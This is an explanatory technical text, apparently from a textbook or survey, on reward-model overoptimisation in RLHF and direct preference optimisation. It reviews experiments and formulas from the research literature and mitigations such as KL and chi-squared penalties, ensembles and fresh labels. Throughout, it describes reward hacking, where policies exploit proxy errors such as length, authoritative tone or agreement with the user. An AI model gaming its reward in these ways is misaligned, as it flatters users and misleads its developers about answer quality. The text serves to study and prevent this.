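P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

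The reference point is the policy whose answers people compared, usually a language model already trained on human-written examples. Like other surrogates fitted to limited data, a reward model can be wrong even at its reference point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists features that reward models tend to overrate, including length, formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user. These features often accompany good answers in the data, but a policy can produce more of them without improving its answers.

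The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. This makes an answer that outscores a share u of all answers n · u^(n−1) times as likely to be returned. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average logarithm of this ratio, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

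Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It usually maximises

average proxy reward − λ · KL(policy‖reference policy),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the common implementation that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score arrives at the end of the answer, while each token incurs a penalty of λ times the log of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. The ideal solution multiplies every answer's reference probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 0.5, a lead of one point makes an answer 7.4 times as likely relative to its rival.

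### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

To find out when a rising proxy reward no longer corresponds to better answers, researchers need to measure the true objective at many points during optimisation, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. This gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

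The gold reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, which is called overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold reward:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients differ between the two methods. R is measured in standard deviations of the gold score and starts at zero.

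Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βd.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers would lower it to 0.66. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.5 when d = 7.4, or 55 nats, and would fall back to zero at 403 nats.

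Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

Larger proxies were more robust. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, while β fell as size increased. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward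 peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, since reinforcement learning diverged much further from the initial policy for the same gain in reward. Some changes to a policy, such as a preference for one synonym over another, increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

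They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation moves the answers outside the range of the training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, when this is true only up to a certain length. Independent, normally distributed noise would not explain the fall, because it would only make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward.

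One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The gold model is therefore also a surrogate for human judgement. The experiment measures the gap between two models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure any further gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

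### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows like the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

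Their mathematical model has a large pool of possible answers with independent, normally distributed gold rewards of standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. No policy that learns only from the comparisons can then gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives two limits, the first from the KL divergence. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its answer is normally distributed. By a standard inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K).

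The second limit on the gain is the amount of comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they give no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of those others is the average. At most about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of that many normal draws, where the maximum counts as zero if every draw is below average. This expected maximum is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

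Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.01. The logarithm is 8.7, so the gain is at most 4.2σ, and a KL budget above 8.7 nats doesn't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget to 11.0 nats and the limit to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with ln(pM), adding about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. Developers can use this rule to increase the budget but not to choose its starting value, because p is an idealised quantity that they can't easily measure.

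Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when M and K are large, a well-chosen set of comparisons allows a gain within a factor of √2 of this limit. Their proxy scores each answer by its average gold reward given the data, so its expected score is correct for every policy, and more optimisation never lowers the expected gold reward. The theory therefore explains why further optimisation stops helping, but not why it starts to do harm. Real proxies must have systematic errors that this ideal one lacks.

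To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and grouped them into 300,000 pairs. For each proxy size, they compared ten models trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They measured the highest gold reward each model reached on 128 new prompts when it chose from up to 8,192 answers, and fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M). The table gives the share of variation that each curve explains for the smallest proxy.

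| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Across all proxy sizes, R² for √(ln M) was between 0.970 and 0.992. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, it was between 0.947 and 0.963. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(ln M) and ln M, which are almost linear functions of each other over this range. With the smallest proxy, the difference between their fits was not statistically significant, and ln M fitted the noisy data slightly better. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better for both larger proxies.

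These fits test the dependence on data but not the advice about K. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and their gold standard was again a model. They propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

### When staying close is enough

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the proxy reward is accurate, but whether it does depends on the proxy's errors. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error.

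Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the proxy reward is U = V + X. The policy that gets the highest proxy reward within a KL divergence of K nats from the original policy raises U by 2√K on average, and half of that gain is in V. At 4 nats, the proxy reward is up by 4 and the true reward by 2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the true reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty is weakened, if the errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently light tails, as normally distributed errors do.

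The result is very different for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that probability is 1/t³. A policy could behave almost exactly like the reference policy but produce answers with an error above t slightly more often. The table compares two such policies that each raise the average proxy reward by at least 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if errors are normal |
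|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 nats | about 5,000 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 nats | about 500,000 nats |

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. The true reward stays the same, because nearly all answers are unchanged and the rest were selected because the proxy overrates them. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the proxy reward removes the problem, although a cap can distort the objective if the true reward also has extreme values, as trading profits do.

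Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences from a chatbot with the larger one. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so rare extreme scores remain possible.

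Kwa and colleagues suggest that the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments may have fallen even with light-tailed errors because the errors depended on the true reward. In their example, the true reward V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But only mediocre answers can be badly overrated, so they make up most of the highest-scoring answers. As selection gets stricter, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to zero.

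### Low average error is not enough

Ma and Zhao's warning that high average accuracy doesn't protect against a bad choice also applies to reward models. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which is worth 0 but scores 1. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but picking the highest-scoring answer overall gives one worth 0.

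| Answers to choose from | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound how bad this can get in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns is at most nε², and their average score is off by at most √(nε²). With ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1, the whole width of the reward scale, for n = 10,000. The paper also proves that the loss can grow at this rate in bad cases, up to logarithmic factors. A test set of 1,000 answers drawn from the reference policy would be little help, since it would miss the faulty answer 90% of the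 time.

Their alternative limits how much more likely an answer can become, using a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. This is the average of (new probability/old probability − 1)² under the reference policy. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so it hardly registers a rare answer that becomes vastly more likely, while the chi-squared divergence rises steeply. With half the chi-squared divergence as the penalty and strength λ, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by

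max(0, (r − c)/λ),

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score, whereas the KL penalty's multiplier, e^(r/λ), grows exponentially.

In the example, a chi-squared penalty with λ = 0.01 gives a cutoff of 0.77. The faulty answer becomes 23 times as likely, so the policy gives it 0.23% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.85. Reducing λ to 0.001 raises the faulty answer's frequency to only 1.4%. A KL penalty can do nearly as well if λ is well chosen. With λ = 0.05, the policy gives the faulty answer 1.3% of the time and the average true reward is 0.84. But the frequency rises to 40% at λ = 0.02 and to over 99% at λ = 0.01.

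Huang and colleagues turn this into a method that needs no training. It samples answers from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. They prove that with the right λ it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for a given ε, and that the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell with more samples, while the new method kept its gains. However, the ideal λ depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown.

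Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same penalty from a different starting point. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages there, then for any new policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Everything on the right can be estimated without the true reward, except ρ.

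Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2, while the expected top score grows much more slowly. The guaranteed gain is 0.27 standard deviations for n = 2, peaks at 0.45 for n = 5 and falls to zero at n = 22. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the actual gain at n = 22 would be 1.5. The guarantee is much lower because the correlation doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated among the top-scoring answers.

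Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties by training a language model against a small reward model and scoring it with a larger one. The results are medians over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training | Gold reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

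Each penalty turned a large loss into a small gain. The difference in reward between them is only half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared does better. But the chi-squared results varied less between runs.

The choice of what to penalise matters more for agents that act over many steps. A small change in each action can gradually lead to very different situations, so Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised changes in the states and actions the agent encounters. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the hand-written proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training without a penalty lowered the true reward to −599, while a KL penalty on the actions gave −73.4 and a chi-squared penalty on the states and actions encountered gave −47.6. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot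 that gives a single answer.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers can apply a KL penalty without access to the true reward, since it needs only the probabilities from two models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty just made the policy stop moving sooner. At the same distance, a penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

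This is compatible with the large benefit in Laidlaw and colleagues' table, because the run without a penalty went far past its peak. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning works without the penalty, but one of its two examples uses rule-based rewards and so has no learned reward model to over-optimise.

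A penalty can also be too restrictive late in training, when the reference policy is far behind the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that weakening the penalty in stages worked noticeably better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically resetting the reference policy to the current policy worked better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate, while a weaker penalty only lets the policy move further. Resets require no new labels, but they also give the reward model no new information about the region the policy has moved into.

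Stopping at the peak would avoid overoptimisation, but locating the peak requires measurements of the true reward, because the proxy keeps rising past it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. Any such guarantee needs some assumption about how far the proxy can be from the true reward, since otherwise even the first step might do harm. In practice, developers can pay for occasional human evaluations and stop when the scores no longer improve. They can also use these evaluations to set the penalty strength λ. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty strengths using the gold reward, so a developer who had to guess the strength might get worse results than those in the table.

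### Ensembles of reward models

Several reward models trained on the same preferences should give similar scores where the data are informative and different scores elsewhere. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the general principle as pessimism, which means lowering an answer's effective reward when the reward model is uncertain about it. The simplest version uses the lowest score in the ensemble. If three models score an answer at 3, 2 and −1, the average is about 1.3 but the pessimistic score is −1, so training is unlikely to push the policy towards that answer.

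*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied this idea with a gold model in place of human judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which reviews the experiments since then, reports that pessimistic scoring can substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately are more robust than those whose members were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Neither kind eliminates the problem, because the members still share some failures. If people in the data tended to prefer longer answers, for example, every member may overrate length, in which case even the lowest score will be too high.

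An ensemble needs no new human judgements, but several models have to score every answer. Disagreement between its models is also an imperfect guide to where new labels are needed. The same review cites a 2022 experiment in which choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Collecting fresh labels

Retraining the reward model on new human judgements of the current policy's answers moves the reference point to the current policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold reward is βd · ln k higher than with a single stage. With the earlier values of β = 0.2 and d = 7.4, four stages would raise it from 1.5 to 3.5. Going from one stage to two adds the most, and each further stage adds less. The estimate assumes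 that α and β are the same for every reward model and that the distances of the stages add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a 70-million-parameter proxy, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments eight times.

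In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and ended up below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training the reward model on the data from all rounds gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats, partly because there was more data. But using only the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so it evidently matters which policy wrote the answers.

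The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method. Averaging the scores (an ensemble) or the weights of reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining the data, and about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With larger proxy reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles improved considerably and came close to the results from combined data.

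Starting each round from the previous round's policy, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, worked worst. After a policy had overoptimised in the second round, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even with new reward models. This was partly because its answers had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to select from. Starting halfway between the old and new policies led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for a fixed number of steps, and note that stopping earlier matters more when the next round builds on the same policy. Restarting from the original policy avoids the problem but discards the policy's progress from earlier rounds.

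## Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model or new answers generated during training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes it as the most widely adopted method of preference-based training. The policy can still overoptimise, because the DPO loss is itself a surrogate, built from a fixed set of answers.

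### From penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, with β as the strength of the KL penalty. For a given prompt, its ideal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer. But we can solve the equation for the reward:

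r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z.

Every policy is therefore ideal for some reward function, and β · ln(π/π_ref) is called its implicit reward. The Z term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), with

m = β · [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))].

If the person preferred A, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

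Minimising this loss gives the same policy as solving the original problem with the true reward, under these assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reference policy gives every answer some probability, and the network can represent the ideal policy.
- The comparisons determine the reward difference between any two answers the policy may give, and training finds the minimum.

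The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because a dataset typically contains only two of the vast number of possible answers to a prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises a theorem showing that methods like DPO need data covering all possible answers to reach the best policy, while reinforcement learning methods that sample their own answers need only partial coverage.

### What the loss leaves free

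Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected answer 0.1. The remaining 0.8 belongs to answers that are not in the data. With β = 1, these policies all fit the comparison well:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Drifted | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
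| Improved | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Closest to the reference | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.883 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The drifted policy makes the preferred answer ten times rarer and the rejected one a thousand times rarer, but the loss depends only on the ratio between these changes. The lost probability goes to the unseen answers. The drifted policy's implicit reward is 2.5 points higher for the unseen answers than for the preferred one, which amounts to predicting that people would choose an unseen answer 93% of the time. No data point contradicts this prediction because nobody was asked to make that comparison.

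The KL penalty in the original problem should discourage this drift, but its effect on unseen answers disappears in the derivation. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that penalising changes only to the answers in the data gives exactly the same loss. They also show that if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as every answer in the data, the ideal policy for this weaker problem cuts the probability of each answer in the data to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value. DPO training does not necessarily reach this policy.

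A larger β doesn't solve this either. If one answer is preferred to another in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever β is.

### Quality peaks early in training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested how far this kind of training can go before quality drops. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of β to let the policies move different distances from the reference. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

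The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, much like the gold reward in experiments with reward models. Runs with larger KL budgets peaked 25% of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. Two related losses, IPO and SLiC, led to the same pattern. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and it stayed closer to the reference model and its win rate fell less.

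The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit them about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula. Each win rate, measured on 256 posts, also has a standard error of about three percentage points.

For DPO, neither the training loss nor the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. We would expect this from the three-answer example, where policies of very different quality have the same loss.

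### Why preferred answers become less likely

The loss permits the drifted policy, but this doesn't explain why training would move towards it. If each answer had its own independent score, gradient descent would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount. In the example, the preferred answer would then have a probability of 0.55 when the loss reached 0.01.

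In a language model, however, the scores depend on each other. The model summarises the prompt as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and every token has its own list. A token's score is the dot product of the two lists. Suppose the lists are (1, 1) for "No", (1, 2) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (0, −1), which is the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Each unit of movement lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 2, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities start at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, two units of movement change them to 0.25, 0.002 and 0.75. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

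*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in real models and calls it likelihood displacement. The paper attributes it to similarity between the internal representations of preferred and rejected answers. In one experiment, each model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

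| Model | Trained preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |

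The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to tokens with the same meaning. The other rows show that some of it can move to tokens with the opposite meaning.

In their next experiment, they tried to train two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the chatbot and labelled refusals as preferable to other answers. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, so most pairs were very similar. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on new requests. Helpfulness can't explain the change, since only refusals were favoured in the training data.

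Razin and colleagues also developed a score for finding harmful pairs. The score is the dot product of the two answers' summed hidden states, minus the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. On sets of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, higher scores consistently meant larger falls in the preferred answers' likelihood, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs made those answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals.

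A fall in the likelihood of the preferred answers is not always a problem, because it matters more which answers gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first. If those answers are then typical samples from the reference policy, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over them is approximately −KL(π_ref‖π), which starts at zero and cannot rise above it. In their experiments, win rates at first improved while the likelihood fell.

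### Later evidence on the decline

Newer experiments have also found the decline. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a 410-million-parameter Pythia model assigned less probability to both preferred and rejected answers, while probability concentrated on outputs it was already confident in. Pipano and colleagues also observed the decline in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These models are small or old by 2026 standards, so it is less certain how much the decline affects the largest current models.

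*ACPO* (2026) reports a milder case in models that handle images and text. The implicit reward of preferred answers rose early in training and then fell to about 2, while the reward of rejected answers fell to −25. Because implicit rewards start at zero, a reward of about 2 means the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference policy.

The consequences are probably worst on tasks where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that when a correct answer loses probability, that probability can easily go to a wrong one.

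A common remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. In the three-answer example, this term would favour the improved policy over the drifted one. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that training with such a term largely suppressed the decline, but its experiments didn't include a run without the term. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

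### A stronger penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty would be too weak even if the derivation did not hide its effect on unseen answers. Like a separate reward model, an implicit reward can have a low average error and still be very wrong on rare answers. The possible error on a new policy's answers grows with the square root of that policy's coverage coefficient C, which is the average of π/π_ref over its own answers and equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from π_ref. If a policy always gives an answer whose reference probability was 0.0001, its KL divergence is only 9.2 nats, but C is 10,000.

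Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. In the DPO loss, this replaces ln(π/π_ref) with

π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref).

The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the implicit reward no longer holds. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are about 485 million and 21.

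Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the trained policy's average reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · ln(N/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies the network can represent, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C belongs to the comparison policy. V limits how far apart the implicit rewards of any two answers can be. The policy can therefore compete with anything the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. DPO's guarantees instead depend on the worst-covered policy the network can represent. The theorem needs these conditions:

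- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
- Both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy.
- The network can represent the ideal policy under the combined penalty.
- The limit V holds for every policy the network can represent.

The bound shows how the data requirement grows with C, but it would be far too loose to certify a real language model. At R = 3, the factor e^(2R) alone is 403. The best β also depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

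Huang and colleagues illustrate the argument with a safe answer worth 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time, and two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0. All remaining answers are worth 0. Suppose each rare answer has a reference probability of 0.005, neither appears in the data, and the fitted reward swaps their values. With β = 0.1, DPO gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and the safe answer 40% of the time. The average true reward is 0.20, worse than the reference policy's 0.255. With the chi-squared term, the safe answer's probability rises to 93% and the average reward to 0.47. Raising β to about 0.2 would improve DPO's average reward to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no β works well for DPO.

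They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same kind of summaries that Rafailov and colleagues used. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and they averaged the win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | With chi-squared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
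| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The new term made training much less sensitive to a small β or too many passes, but at the standard setting of one pass and β = 0.05 it made no clear difference. At that β, it also didn't prevent a decline after four passes. Part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty, since at equal β it kept the policy much closer to the reference.

The chi-squared term also doesn't fully remove the freedom in the three-answer example. At β = 1, the new loss is 0.009 for the drifted policy and 0.001 for the improved one, so both fit almost perfectly. If we apply Pipano and colleagues' analysis to the combined penalty, the 37% limit rises only to 57%. They propose a different penalty that raises it to 100%. This penalty reduced the decline in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and performed about as well as DPO. Their loss is still almost zero for the drifted policy, because it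 uses only the two answers in each pair.

The condition that comparisons come from the reference policy often fails too. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with answers from many models, including GPT-4. Their method, which doesn't need this condition, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and bases each answer's probability on the lowest that any of them assigns. They report consistent improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but their guarantee covers only small problems in which the policy can store a separate probability for each answer.

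### Collecting new preferences during training

New comparisons can correct the drift directly. The drifted policy gives unseen answers 99% of the time, so a new sample would contain them. If people still prefer the original answer to one of these, the loss on that comparison is 2.6, and its gradient pushes the original answer's probability back up. If they prefer the new answer, the drift was an improvement. The chi-squared penalty cannot distinguish these cases because it contains no information about people's preferences for the unseen answers.

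It is better to collect the comparisons before the policy has moved far. Under the reference policy, 16% of sampled pairs would contain the preferred answer and an unseen one, compared with only 2% under the drifted policy. But sampling once at the start isn't enough, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed using pairs from the model they were about to train. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses repeated sampling and proves that, if each batch is large enough, the data cover the relevant answers better as the policy improves, which leads to fast convergence.

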